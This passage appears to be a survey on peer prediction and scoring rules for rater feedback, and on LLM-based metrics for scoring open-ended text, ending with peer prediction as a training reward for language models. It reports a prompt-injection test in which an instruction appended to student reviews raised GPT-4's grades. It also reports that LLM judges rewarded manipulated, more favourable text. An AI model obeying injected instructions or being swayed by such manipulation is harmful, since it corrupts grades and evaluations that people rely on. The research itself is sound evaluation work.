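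Raters can also differ in what they value. Ana and Ben may both see that the reply is frank, read it with equal care and know how most people would respond to it, but Ana likes frankness and Ben doesn't. Neither has made an error for the scorer to correct. Moving a cutoff wouldn't make them agree, because they would rank a frank reply and a gentle one in opposite orders.

### When honesty costs a minority money

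Peer prediction can push people with unusual values to report the opposite of what they think. Suppose a chatbot gives blunt and gentle replies equally often, and raters report whether each reply is "good". The table shows how often the raters find the replies good.

| | Blunt replies | Gentle replies |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (80% of raters) | 90% | 30% |
| Group B (20% of raters) | 20% | 80% |
| All raters | 76% | 40% |

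The scorer uses the method of Miller and colleagues, which turns each report into a forecast of a peer's report. He draws the peer at random from all the raters. He knows the last row of the table but not which group anyone belongs to. If everyone is honest, 65.5% of "good" reports are about blunt replies, so after a "good" report he forecasts that the peer will say "good" with probability

0.655 × 0.76 + 0.345 × 0.40 = 0.636

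Only 28.6% of "not good" reports are about blunt replies, so after one of those his forecast is 0.503.

Now suppose a member of group B judges a reply "not good", and this reaction is all she has to go on. There is an 80% chance that the reply is blunt, and most people like blunt replies, so she expects her peer to say "good" with probability

0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.688

This is closer to 0.636 than to 0.503, so she does better by reporting "good". If she judges a reply "good", it is probably gentle, and she expects her peer to report "good" with probability 0.472. This is closer to 0.503 than to 0.636, so she does better by reporting "not good". The table gives the expected quadratic rewards when the peer is honest.

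| Rater's judgement | Expects peer to say "good" | Reward for reporting "good" | Reward for reporting "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, good | 0.670 | 0.778 | 0.751 |
| Group A, not good | 0.445 | 0.717 | 0.750 |
| Group B, good | 0.472 | 0.724 | 0.750 |
| Group B, not good | 0.688 | 0.783 | 0.751 |

Nobody has a reason to change if everyone in group B reverses their answers, because members of A still do best by being honest and members of B do best by reversing. The scorer then sees 88% approval of blunt replies and 28% approval of gentle ones, which makes raters appear to agree more than they do. The overall share of "good" reports remains 58%, so the scorer can't use it to detect the reversal.

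The problem can also affect the majority. If raters notice whether a reply is blunt, they all expect 76% approval for a blunt reply and 40% for a gentle one, whatever they think of it themselves. Every rater, including members of group A who disagree, then does best by saying "good" to blunt replies and "not good" to gentle ones.

### Why different payments don't help

No other choice of payments would fix the original example. A rater's expected reward for either report depends only on the probability she gives to the reply being blunt, and it changes linearly with that probability. Members of group A put the probability at 75% after judging a reply "good" and at 12.5% after judging it "not good". To keep them honest, the payments must favour "good" at 75% and "not good" at 12.5%. The advantage of saying "good" therefore grows with the probability, so the payments must also favour "good"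 at 80%. A member of group B believes the probability is 80% after judging a reply "not good", so she would expect to earn more by misreporting her judgement. This holds however many peers the scorer compares her with, as long as he uses only their reports on that reply and can't tell the groups apart.

*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) summarises a general result that Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings proved in 2015. A mechanism that collects only people's judgements can't give a mixed population a strict incentive to be honest unless the distribution of those judgements is known.

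The Peer Truth Serum lets raters who give the same answer hold different beliefs, but it doesn't help group B. Faltings and colleagues still assume that raters start with the same expectations and that judging an item "good" makes a rater expect more "good" answers from others. In group B, judging an item "good" lowers the expected share of "good" answers from 58% to 47%. If the published shares are 58% "good" and 42% "not good", a member of B who judges a reply "not good" expects to earn 1.19 for answering "good" and 0.74 for answering honestly.

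They also describe a simpler case in which raters don't need to share any expectations. If each rater thinks their own observation is the most likely one for others to make too, the scorer can just pay for agreement. This might work for people who count the customers in the same restaurant at the same time, but it wouldn't work for diners' opinions of the food, for the same reason that paying for agreement failed with eBay buyers.

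Asking raters for forecasts doesn't by itself protect group B. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum with a very large panel, a member of B who judges a reply "not good" has an expected information score of 0.09 for saying "good" and −0.25 for answering honestly. When she finds a reply good, her forecast of a peer's approval falls, so the method of Witkowski and Parkes would record her judgement as "not good".

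### Drawing peers from the same group

Suppose instead that the scorer knows who belongs to group B and compares each member's answer with another member's. A rater in group B expects her peer to say "good" with probability 0.68 if she judged the reply "good", and 0.32 if she judged it "not good". If the scorer uses these forecasts, her expected score is 0.782 when she answers honestly and 0.653 when she reverses her answer. Honesty would still give her the higher expected score if the scorer kept the pooled forecasts of 0.636 and 0.503.

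He could also keep drawing peers from the whole population and change the forecasts. For a member of group B, he would enter what she would expect, 0.472 after "good" and 0.688 after "not good". Either way, he has to know her group.

Asking her which group she belongs to may not be enough. Suppose the scorer compares people within the groups they claim to belong to. A member of B who claims to belong to A and reverses all her answers earns 0.791 on average, slightly more than the 0.782 she would earn by being honest about both her group and her answers. She gains because members of A are easier to predict than members of B.

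### Grouping raters by how they answer

Agarwal and colleagues infer groups of raters from the reports. Their method builds on correlated agreement, which rewards pairs of answers that occur together more often than by chance. It uses a separate list of rewarded answer pairs for each pair of groups, whereas the original version uses the same list for everyone.

In the blunt-and-gentle example, members of the same group tend to give the same answer, and members of different groups tend to give opposite answers. The scorer therefore rewards matching answers within a group and opposite answers between groups. An honest rater from either group scores 0.18 on average, whichever group her peer comes from. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule rewards only matches and draws peers from everyone, so honest members of A would average 0.108 and honest members of B would average −0.108. Agarwal and colleagues expect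 that rule to work for most reasonable kinds of difference between raters when there are only two answers, but it fails when a minority has the opposite taste.

In principle, the scorer could learn a separate list for each pair of raters. But 100 raters make 4,950 pairs, and for each pair he would need many items that both raters had judged. If the raters fall into two groups, he needs only three lists: one for pairs within each group and one for pairs across the groups. He can sort raters into groups by checking whether two raters' answers relate in the same way to a third rater's.

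Agarwal and colleagues prove that no strategy, even a coordinated one, earns a rater more than a small margin above what honesty earns, and that ignoring the items earns strictly less than honesty. Part of the margin comes from having too few reports and shrinks as more arrive. The rest comes from treating everyone in a group as alike, and more data can't remove it unless the scorer also allows more groups.

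The payments no longer give the minority a reason to hide its views, but even with the guarantee, they don't penalise it for doing so. If members of B reversed all their answers from the start, the scorer would place them with A, and they would still earn 0.18.

How the scorer uses the reports after paying for them also matters. Agarwal and colleagues imagine "accurate" graders, "extremal" ones who give only the best and worst marks, and "contrarian" ones who swap good and bad marks. Group B would look contrarian. A scorer can pay contrarians fairly by learning how their answers relate to everyone else's. But if he also uses this relationship to estimate a reply's true quality, as people do with similar statistical models of raters' errors, he will count a "not good" from group B as evidence that the reply is good. This correction is sensible if a grader has misread the scale, but it reverses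 the vote of a rater who dislikes blunt replies.

The researchers tested the grouping on eight crowdsourcing datasets, with between 10 and 766 workers. The tasks included identifying dog breeds, judging the sentiment of tweets and deciding whether a bird was a duck. When the number of groups was 15% of the number of workers, the average worker could gain less than 20% of her expected payment by lying, though for the largest dataset that meant about 115 groups. They also used the known correct labels to describe each worker's behaviour, and assumed that the scorer had enough data to learn the relationships between groups without error. The test shows that workers have similar patterns of error on questions with correct answers, but not how well the method would work for differences in taste or how people would behave if they were paid this way.

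### An expert who knows the other raters

Grouping requires many items, but the mechanisms in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) need only one question and three people. In the paper's example, friends watch a political debate and care about different things. One values argument and presentation, while another values description and presentation. Alice acts as the expert, and Bob and Chloe each say who won. The scorer then randomly picks either Bob or Chloe as the target, whose answer Alice has to predict. The other is the source, whose answer she will see.

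Alice first predicts the target's answer from her own impression of the debate, then predicts it again after seeing the source's answer. The scorer pays Alice the logarithmic score of both predictions, so she should state what she believes. The scorer pays the target the score of the second prediction minus the score of the first. The source's payment depends only on the first prediction, which the source can't affect. Since Bob and Chloe don't know which role they will have, each should answer as a target would.

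The target scores well if the source's answer makes Alice find the target's answer more likely. In the blunt-and-gentle example, this rewards honesty even when the target is from group B and the other two are from group A. Suppose Alice likes a reply. She thinks there is a 65% chance that the target will say "not good", because the reply is probably blunt. When the source also says "good", she raises this to 74%. Averaged over all cases, a target who judges the reply "not good" expects a score of 0.034 if she says so and −0.142 if she says "good". A target who judges it "good" expects 0.041 if she says so and −0.112 if she says "not good".

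Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that the three people earn more in total from it than from any other equilibrium, except those in which people only relabel the answers. The scorer must use the logarithmic rule when paying the target. In their example with three possible answers, the quadratic rule would pay the target 0.088 for honesty and 0.099 for misreporting one of the answers. A second version of the mechanism pays the source for improving the prediction, and honesty is then an equilibrium under any strictly proper rule.

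Alice, Bob and Chloe can differ in what they like, but they must start with the same beliefs about how each of them tends to judge debates. Alice must also know who the target is, or at least what type of person the target is. If she mistook the target from group B for a randomly chosen rater, the target would again earn more by reversing her own answer.

A human expert has the advantage of seeing the item. Schoenebeck and Yu mention two people who agree about dramatic films but always disagree about comedies. A scorer with only their past ratings would find a weak relationship between the two sets of ratings and apply it to every film. Someone who knew both people and saw that the film was a comedy could predict that they would disagree. Ratings of chatbots may have the same problem if two people want the same things from tax advice but different things from advice about grief.

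### Who belongs to which group

The scorer still has to decide how to define the groups. He could use nationality, age or another recorded characteristic, but people with the same nationality may have different tastes. Suppose group B is a country and one of its citizens shares the tastes of group A. The scorer rewards her for agreeing with her compatriots and for disagreeing with members of A. If she answers honestly, she usually does the opposite, so she loses 0.18 on average, and she could gain 0.18 by reversing all her answers. The members of B were in the same position when the scorer ignored groups.

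Agarwal and colleagues instead sort people by their answers, because characteristics may be unrecorded or unrelated to how people judge. Small differences within a group then do little harm, because only the list of rewarded pairs affects the payments. How strongly two members agree doesn't matter, as long as they agree more often than by chance. But the scorer still chooses the number of groups, and the grouping depends on which replies people happened to rate. If a batch contained only requests for tax advice, Ana and Ben might be placed in the same group.

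Smaller groups describe their members better but are harder to learn about. In the example, the probability that two members of a group both say "good" is 0.09 higher than it would be by chance. The scorer needs about 30 shared replies to be reasonably confident that this difference is positive, and would need more than 600 if the difference were 0.02.

Groups found in this way are also hard to interpret. A scorer who knows only that 20% of raters fall into "cluster 2" can pay them properly but can't say whom they represent, and so can't tell a developer that, for example, 20% of a country's adults dislike blunt replies.

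### Measuring differences between groups

Two public datasets help researchers study how groups differ in their views of chatbots. DICES contains many people's safety ratings of the same conversations, along with the raters' backgrounds. PRISM links people's ratings of chatbot replies to surveys about who they are and what they want from a chatbot. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two groups' ratings may come from the topics they raised as well as from their tastes. Topic choice can't explain such differences in DICES, where the groups rated the same conversations, but DICES can't show what each group would have chosen to talk about.

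Either kind of dataset can make important differences between groups look unimportant. In the blunt-and-gentle example, the two groups prefer opposite kinds of reply. A forecaster who knows whether a reply is blunt but not who is rating it has an average quadratic loss of 0.211, and learning the rater's group reduces this to 0.152. Group membership therefore accounts for only 28% of the disagreement, and the other 72% is between members of the same group. The group share is low because group B is small and neither group is unanimous. Nationality or age can likewise have a modest overall effect but make a large difference for a minority.

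Raters can also behave differently without having different values. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which volunteers judged whether images showed a supernova. The volunteers fell into five groups with distinct patterns of answers, even though each image had a correct answer.

### The case for treating disagreement as error

Machine learning researchers have traditionally viewed disagreement between raters as mostly noise. Plank, who disagrees with this view, writes that researchers commonly either combine the answers into a single label, by majority vote or a statistical model, or discard the items on which raters disagree. Combining the answers was still the most widely adopted solution when she wrote in 2022.

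Some evidence supports this view. Faltings and colleagues cite studies in which paid online workers often gave inaccurate answers because they were saving effort, lacked competence or were careless. Wu's experiment with swapped replies suggests that some recorded preferences are weak, and Guerdan and colleagues showed that unclear questions can create disagreement. Plank says that researchers have largely overlooked methods for detecting mistakes in labels.

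Even so, discarding divided items is a poor remedy. Plank cites a 2015 study by Jamison and Gurevych in which training only on high-agreement items could make a model perform worse. This undermines the assumption that the discarded labels were useless, but it doesn't prove that the disagreement was meaningful, because discarding items also leaves less data to learn from.

The pattern of answers can sometimes rule out carelessness. A rater who presses buttons at random approves of half of all replies, so adding random answers moves a group's approval rates towards 50% and never past it. Random answers therefore could not turn group A's 90% approval of blunt replies into group B's 20%. But a misunderstanding could, if group B's form used a scale on which 1 was the best mark and its members assumed it was the worst.

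Carelessness can also look like a difference in values. If members of group A answered at random 60% of the time, their approval would be 66% for blunt replies and 42% for gentle ones, and a researcher might conclude that they only mildly preferred blunt replies. Repeating the question would help tell the two apart, because careless raters would contradict themselves more often.

Better instructions are harder to evaluate. If a developer tells all raters that blunt replies are good, the raters will agree more, but group B will not like blunt replies any more than before. A rise in agreement shows that the original question was unclear only if the new instructions explained the question rather than telling raters which answer to give. Plank points out that the usual definition of reliable data assumes that labels follow a given standard, and asks which standard that should be.

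She recommends that researchers publish each rater's labels instead of only the combined result, along with anonymous identifiers, the raters' backgrounds and the time each answer took. Someone who suspects carelessness could then check whether the dissenting answers came from raters who rushed.

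## Scoring open-ended text

When a member of group B clicks "no", a developer can't tell whether she dislikes frankness, misread the reply or pressed the wrong button. She could explain her answer in a written comment, such as "It lists her faults before she has had time to take in the bad news", but comments are much harder to score than clicks.

A scoring rule needs a list of possible outcomes so that a forecaster can give each one a probability, but nobody can list every comment people might write. Another rater might make the same judgement but write "The criticism should have waited", which shares only the word "the" with the first comment. A third might make a different point that is just as good, such as that the sympathy sounds insincere.

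Language models assign probabilities to text one word or part of a word at a time. A scorer could apply the logarithmic rule to these probabilities, but the score would depend heavily on wording. Wu and Hartline (2024) point out in *Elicitation GPT* that "I don't know" scores lower than wrong answers under this method, because people rarely write it.

Counting shared words is also a poor way to score open-ended text. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) scored students' reviews of one another's project proposals and compared the scores with an instructor's grades for those reviews. The grades had a correlation of 0.02 with BLEU and −0.24 with ROUGE-L, two standard measures of shared wording. By the ROUGE-L measure, reviews that shared more wording with other reviews tended to get worse grades.

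### From a review to a set of claims

If an expert has written about the same item, a scorer can treat the expert's text as the truth and break both it and the text being scored into claims. Wu and Hartline did this for university courses in which students review one another's homework and the instructor also reviews each submission.

ElicitationGPT first has GPT-4 list the points made in the instructor's reviews of one assignment, such as "the base case of the proof is correct". For each submission, GPT-4 records whether the instructor's review agrees or disagrees with each point. The share of submissions on which the instructor agrees becomes the prior for that point. GPT-4 then classifies a student's review as agreeing with, disagreeing with or not mentioning each point, and a proper scoring rule scores this classification against the instructor's.

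Suppose the instructor finds the base case wrong in a quarter of the submissions. The V-shaped rule, one of the rules Wu and Hartline build on, then gives the student the following scores for this point.

| Student's review | Instructor says right | Instructor says wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Says right | 0.67 | 0 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Says wrong | 0.33 | 1 |

A student who always reaches the same verdict as the instructor averages 0.75, while one who hasn't read the submission has an expected score of 0.5 whatever she writes. Wu and Hartline prove that the second student can't expect to score higher than she would by saying "I don't know", even if she knows how to exploit GPT-4's reading errors.

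The guarantee of honesty for students who have read the submission also assumes that a student either knows the instructor's verdict on a point or knows only how often each verdict occurs. The guarantee can fail for a student with a vague suspicion. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the base case is wrong, her expected score is 0.6 for saying "wrong", 0.5 for saying nothing and 0.4 for saying "right". She therefore maximizes her expected score by writing that the base case is wrong, although she thinks it is probably right.

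Wu and Hartline tested the method on three courses with 12 to 24 student reviewers each. Their most consistent version scored only the two topics with the most points, so that students couldn't earn much from easy remarks about length or typos. Its scores had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the instructor's scores for the reviews in all three courses. Asking GPT-4 to grade each review against the instructor's own review gave correlations of 0.84, 0.73 and 0.43.

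ElicitationGPT's scores correlated more strongly with students' overall grades (0.59 to 0.65) than the instructor's own scores of the written reviews did (0.47 to 0.55). Wu and Hartline take this as a sign that the method's scores are less noisy than the instructor's. But overall grades also reflect homework and exams, and with so few students the difference could be due to chance. The method depended on a capable model. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the correlation with the instructor's scores fell from 0.65 to 0.18 in one course and from 0.65 to 0.11 in another.

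Asking GPT-4 for a grade directly has a different weakness, which is that instructions written into a review can raise its grade. Wu and Hartline added a sentence to the end of each student's review telling the model to give a slightly higher score. The average score rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale, even though the prompt had warned GPT-4 about such tricks.

### Fitting the rule to an instructor's marks

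Many proper rules could score the same claims, and some match an instructor's sense of a good review better than others. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) search for the proper rule whose scores come closest to the marks an instructor has already given.

Each point has six numbers, one for each combination of the student's response (agree, disagree or stay silent) and the instructor's (agree or disagree). The computer chooses the numbers that minimise the squared error between the rule's scores and the instructor's marks, provided that honest reporting has the highest expected score. The fitted rule must therefore remain proper even if the instructor's marks reward padding or guesswork.

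On 22 homework assignments from two courses, with marks out of ten, the fitted rule had an average squared error of 1.73, compared with 3.74 for giving every review the average mark and 9.54 for the original ElicitationGPT. The correlation with the marks for individual reviews rose from 0.29 to 0.72. However, each assignment had only about 23 reviews, which is few for choosing six numbers per point.

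The fitted numbers also show what the instructor cares about. In one assignment, the rule gave considerable weight to whether the algorithm's logic was correct and very little to whether the submission was well structured.

### When instructors differ

Treating one instructor's review as the truth is reasonable for questions such as whether the base case is right, but less so for whether a proof is too terse, because good instructors have different standards.

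Suppose instructors call a quarter of all proofs too terse, so the table's scores apply, and a student reviews a proof that half the instructors would call too terse. If she doesn't know which instructor will review it, her expected score is 0.67 for calling it too terse, 0.50 for saying nothing and 0.33 for calling its length right. She should call it too terse even if she thinks its length is ideal, and her review won't show that instructors are evenly split. If she knows which instructor will review it, she should write what that instructor would write. Fitting the rule to that instructor's marks as well lets one person decide both which claims are true and which ones matter.

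The instructor can also miss something. Wu and Hartline count silence as approval, so if the instructor overlooks a faulty base case, a student who spots it gets 0.33, less than she would get for not mentioning it. Lu and colleagues treat an unmentioned point as unknown, which removes this penalty under the V-shaped rule but doesn't reward the student for finding the fault. If the instructor never raises a point in any review of the assignment, it isn't on the list, so students get no credit for raising it.

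### Another person's text in place of the truth

There is no authoritative review of whether a reply to a job applicant is tactful, but a scorer can collect comments from several raters and use one rater's comment as a reference for another's. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the peer prediction method of Miller and colleagues to this situation. It uses a language model to forecast one rater's text from another's, so the scorer doesn't need to know the prior.

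The scorer puts the candidate text *x* in the model's prompt and finds the probability that the model gives to each successive word of the reference text *y*. Multiplying these gives P(*y* | *x*), the probability of the whole reference text. The candidate text's score is ln P(*y* | *x*), so its writer does well if her comment makes the other person's comment easier to predict. Lu and his co-authors call this the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism, or GPPM.

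"Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models" scores a review by how well it helps a language model predict a peer's review of the same item. The paper proves that if the model's forecasts are close enough to the true probabilities, and the peer is careful and honest, no reviewer can gain more than a small amount by being careless or dishonest. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so nobody can check directly how close the forecasts are. In a test on reviews of machine learning papers, average scores fell when a GPT-4 review replaced a human one, and fell further with a GPT-3.5 review.

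GEM, the method that Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues proposed, subtracts the probability that the model gives to the reference text without seeing the candidate:

score = ln P(*y* | *x*) − ln P(*y*)

Subtracting the second term doesn't change the reviewer's incentives, because she can't affect it. Every long text has a very low probability, and the subtraction keeps this from lowering the scores of reviewers whose reference text is long. If the probabilities are right, the average score is the mutual information between the two people's comments.

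Two comments can help predict each other just because both use bullet points. GEM therefore has another language model rewrite all the texts in a uniform style first, which raised the correlation with the instructor's grades from 0.30 to 0.43 in the test on project proposals. A variant called GEM-S shows the scoring model a summary of the item, such as a paper's abstract, so that a reviewer gets no credit for repeating it. This raised the correlation to 0.48. Asking GPT-4o to grade the reviews directly gave a correlation of 0.54.

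### A matched and an unrelated reference

TVD-MI, which Zachary Robertson and Sanmi Koyejo proposed in 2025, doesn't need the probability of any text. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer who asks a language model a question such as "Do these two reports describe the same item?" twice, first about the candidate and a reference text on the same item, then about the candidate and a reference text on an unrelated item. A "yes" counts as ½ and a "no" as −½, and the score is the first answer minus the second.

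The 2026 paper introduces a statement-based version. A language model splits each reference text into statements and checks which of them the candidate supports. The score is the share of the matched reference's statements that the candidate supports, minus the same share for the unrelated reference.

For example, suppose a rater comments on a reply: "It lists her faults before she has had time to take in the bad news." The matched reference is another rater's comment on the same reply: "The reply names faults in her application. The criticism should have waited. The advice itself is sound." The unrelated reference is about a reply on tax: "It explains the deadline correctly. It leaves out the penalty. The tone is polite." With the table's invented probabilities for GEM, the comment makes the matched reference 20 times as likely and the unrelated one 2.5 times as likely. Even the unrelated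 reference becomes more likely because all three texts use short, plain sentences.

| Method | Matched reference | Unrelated reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | ln 20 = 3.0 | ln 2.5 = 0.9 | 2.1 |
| TVD-MI | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Statement-level version | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

GEM uses only the matched reference, so its score is 3.0, of which perhaps 0.9 reflects style. The other two methods use the difference. An empty comment such as "The advice is sound and the tone is polite" supports one statement in each reference, so its statement-level score is zero.

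Subtracting the unrelated reference removes chance agreement, like the subtraction in Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. TVD-MI and its statement-level version estimate a form of mutual information based on total variation:

½ Σ |P(*x*, *y*) − P(*x*) P(*y*)|

The sum runs over all possible pairs of texts.

### How much a manipulation can gain

These metrics only estimate shared information, so someone can game them by rewriting a comment to exploit errors in the estimate. If the metrics measured shared information exactly, the data-processing inequality would rule this out.

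Let *I* be the information that honest comments share with the references, and *I*′ the information left after the manipulation. Suppose that the metric's average score is within ε of the truth both for the honest comments and for the manipulated ones. Then

manipulated score ≤ *I*′ + ε ≤ *I* + ε ≤ honest score + 2ε

The first step holds because the metric can overestimate the manipulated comments by at most ε. The second step is the data-processing inequality. The last step holds because the metric can underestimate the honest comments by at most ε. If ε is 0.05, a manipulation can raise the average score by at most 0.1.

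The statement-level metric puts a tighter limit on what manipulation can gain. Xu and colleagues show that the metric's average never exceeds the true shared information, because yes/no answers cannot separate matched from unrelated references better than that information allows. A manipulation can therefore gain at most the amount by which the metric underestimates the shared information in the honest comments.

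Neither limit is very informative if the language model interprets text poorly. The 2ε argument also requires the metric to be accurate on manipulated text, which may be unlike any text the model handles well. Xu and colleagues call this a strong condition and rely on experiments instead.

### A test on seven datasets

The 2026 comparison covered three sets of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. Four of the seven datasets had numerical human ratings of each text. The researchers used these ratings to check whether texts that people rated highly also scored highly on the metrics.

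The next experiment tested whether six kinds of damage to a text lowered its score. Some texts were replaced with ones about a different item, and others lost every other sentence, with or without a language model filling the gaps. Others were cut to about a tenth of their length, had their verdicts reversed, or were replaced with texts written from superficial information such as an abstract or a headline. Not every kind of damage made sense for every dataset, so there were 37 tests. A metric missed the damage in a test if its average score didn't fall significantly.

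Another 30 tests used manipulations meant to raise scores without adding information. A language model rephrased the texts, made them more favourable, less favourable or more hedged, or exaggerated their claims. In another manipulation, the researchers added the same meaningless sentences to every text. A metric failed if its average score rose significantly.

Four LLM judges also scored each text directly by comparing it with a reference. The table shows two of these judges.

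| Metric | Homework reviews | Project reviews | Summaries | Medical answers | Degradations missed (of 37) | Manipulations rewarded (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level version | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |

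The middle four columns are correlations with human ratings. An LLM judge had the highest correlation on every dataset, but manipulations raised the judges' scores far more often. For the other two judges, 19 manipulations raised GPT-5-mini's scores and 20 raised Claude Haiku 4.5's.

These increases varied widely in size. When a model rephrased reviews of machine learning papers, scores rose by 0.25 standard deviations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 0.07 with GEM. When it made reviews more favourable, GPT-4o-mini's scores rose by 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations.

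The statement-level metric resisted every manipulation, apparently because asking whether a comment supports a particular statement leaves less room for style to influence the answer than asking how good the comment is. A better language model doesn't seem to be the reason. The metric used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check statements, and 20 manipulations raised the scores that the same model gave as a judge.

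### How far to trust the comparison

A metric passes a manipulation test if its score doesn't rise significantly, so a metric that hardly responds to anything would pass every test. Such insensitivity probably explains part of TVD-MI's perfect record, since TVD-MI also missed 15 of the 37 degradations. It is a less plausible explanation for the statement-level metric, which missed only three.

All three of those misses involved texts written from superficial information, and the LLM judges did worse on the same texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated them 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals for medical answers and 0.69 higher for the other set of answers. Xu and colleagues count these increases as failures. But in a question-answering task, the superficial information was the question, which is all many people have when they write an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the replacements,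 and some may have been better than the originals, in which case the judges were right to prefer them.

Rephrasing raises a similar doubt. The prompt allowed the model to reorganise a review but not to add facts, and readers may find a reorganised review more useful. If so, a metric that does not measure this improvement is robust partly because it leaves out something people value. The low correlations for the statement-level metric are consistent with this. Its correlation of 0.20 with ratings of homework reviews accounts for only about 4% of the variation in their ranks.

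Xu and colleagues, who ran the comparison, also devised GEM, GPPM and the statement-level metric. They chose the manipulations in advance, but someone paid according to one of these metrics would look for its particular weaknesses. Xu and colleagues recommend tests in which an adversary searches for text that raises the score.

Results so far suggest that the statement-level metric is the better choice when the score determines pay, and an LLM judge is better when writers have no reason to game it, such as when a developer analyses old, unpaid comments.

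### Habits and biases that two texts share

All methods that use another person's text assume the two texts are related only through the item. If two raters both begin every comment with "Overall", the unrelated reference begins that way too, and the subtraction removes the benefit. The subtraction doesn't remove a shared bias that varies from item to item. If reviewers praise any paper from a famous laboratory, their praise matches on those papers and not on others, so the metric counts the bias as information. The same happens in peer prediction when raters judge replies by their length.

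Language models make this more likely. In 2024 Xu and colleagues warned that if all the reference reviews came from GPT-4o, GEM might unfairly rank GPT-4o as the best reviewer. Rewriting the texts in a uniform style wouldn't help much, because a model's reviews of the same paper may also raise similar points.

A scorer can subtract the effect of a known cue by including it in the summary given to the language model, but must decide which cues are superficial. When Xu and colleagues used GEM to rank language models as reviewers, several large models scored higher than human reviewers, even when the scoring model could see the paper's abstract. Human reviewers ranked highest when the scoring model could also see the strengths and weaknesses stated by the papers' authors. The researchers suggest that the reviewing models were good at finding and repeating those statements, which human reviewers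 often leave out. Whether repeating them improves a review depends on whether its readers have read the paper.

### A correct point that nobody else makes

Suppose one rater notices that a "fault" the chatbot found in the user's application was a requirement of the job. This may be the most important point to make about the reply. But if only one rater in twenty notices it, and each reference makes five points, mentioning it adds an average of 0.01 to her statement-level score. An obvious point that half of the raters make adds 0.10. Averaging over more references makes her score less noisy but doesn't change these averages, so a rater with time for only one point will score higher on average by making the obvious one.

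False claims don't lower her score either. If she falsely adds that the reply misspells the user's name, neither share changes, because no reference text mentions the misspelling. None of the manipulations in the 2026 comparison added specific false claims like this. The scorer could also split the rater's own comment into statements and deduct points for each one the references don't support. That would discourage inventions, but it would also penalise the rater who noticed the chatbot's mistake, because the scorer can't tell an original observation from a false one without examining the reply himself.

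### Whose ratings and whose references

To calculate the correlations with human ratings, Xu and colleagues averaged the scores of annotators who had rated the same text, then compared the metric's score with that single average. If six annotators give a comment five points and four give it one, the average is 3.4, a score none of them gave. A metric that agreed with the four would look inaccurate.

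The reference texts can also put a minority at a disadvantage. If every comment were just the statement "good" or "not good", the statement-level score would be the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's, which rewards members of group B for reversing their verdicts on blunt and gentle replies.

Real comments also contain descriptions that both groups can agree on, such as "it lists three faults". An honest member of group B would earn something for these, but she would earn more by keeping them and reversing her verdicts. Taking her references only from group B would remove this incentive, though the scorer would have to pay enough members of that group to write comments.

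## Language models scored and trained by peer prediction

Paying people from every group to write comments is expensive, but a language model can write thousands in an hour. A scorer can therefore use models as raters and apply peer prediction to their answers. Developers can also use the scores as a training reward, hoping that models will learn to give honest answers even when nobody can check them.

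Models differ from human raters in ways that matter for the theory. A scorer can ask a model the same question many times, without it remembering its earlier answers, to see how much its answers vary. Payments influence human raters only if they understand the payments or trust the scorer, whereas training directly makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. An equilibrium guarantees only that a rater can't gain by changing alone, but if a model's peers are copies of itself, training changes all of them together. Models also learn from much of the same text, so they often make the same mistakes.

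### Source, target and expert

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen adapted the three-person mechanism of Schoenebeck and Yu to language models. Several models, called participants, answer a question. One acts as the source and another as the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's answer. The source's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, the same quantity that GEM uses.

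If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the source scores ln 3, or 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores −0.69. Participants take turns in each role, and their final score is their average score as a source. They score nothing as targets, but they don't know which role they have when they answer.

The expert is given three earlier questions with answers from "Alice" and "Bob", then a new question with Alice's answer, and it predicts Bob's answer without judging who is right. The researchers record the probability it gives to Bob's actual answer. Most answers were 300 to 1,000 words long and included the participant's reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score far more than the final answer does.

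The source can score well without agreeing with the target. Someone who knows that Maine is the closest state to Africa can often guess that other people will say Florida. In principle, an expert who sees the correct answer can make the same guess, though a very small model may not be able to.

### What the theorems assume

By the first theorem, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium if participants and experts share a common prior. Experts earn the logarithmic score of both predictions, as in the original mechanism.

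The theorem also states that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score, but the proof covers only the participants. An expert would earn more if all participants always gave the same answer, because that answer would be easy to predict.

Models trained on different data probably don't share a prior. The second theorem allows for this by treating each prior as an independent draw from one population of priors. It assumes two limits: *I*₀ on how much one participant's answer can change the log-probability of another's, and *L*₀ on how much two priors can differ in the log-probability they give to the same answer. With *n* participants, *m* experts and *k* possible answers, it requires

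*m*, *n* ≥ 16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε × ln[(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε + *k*/δ]

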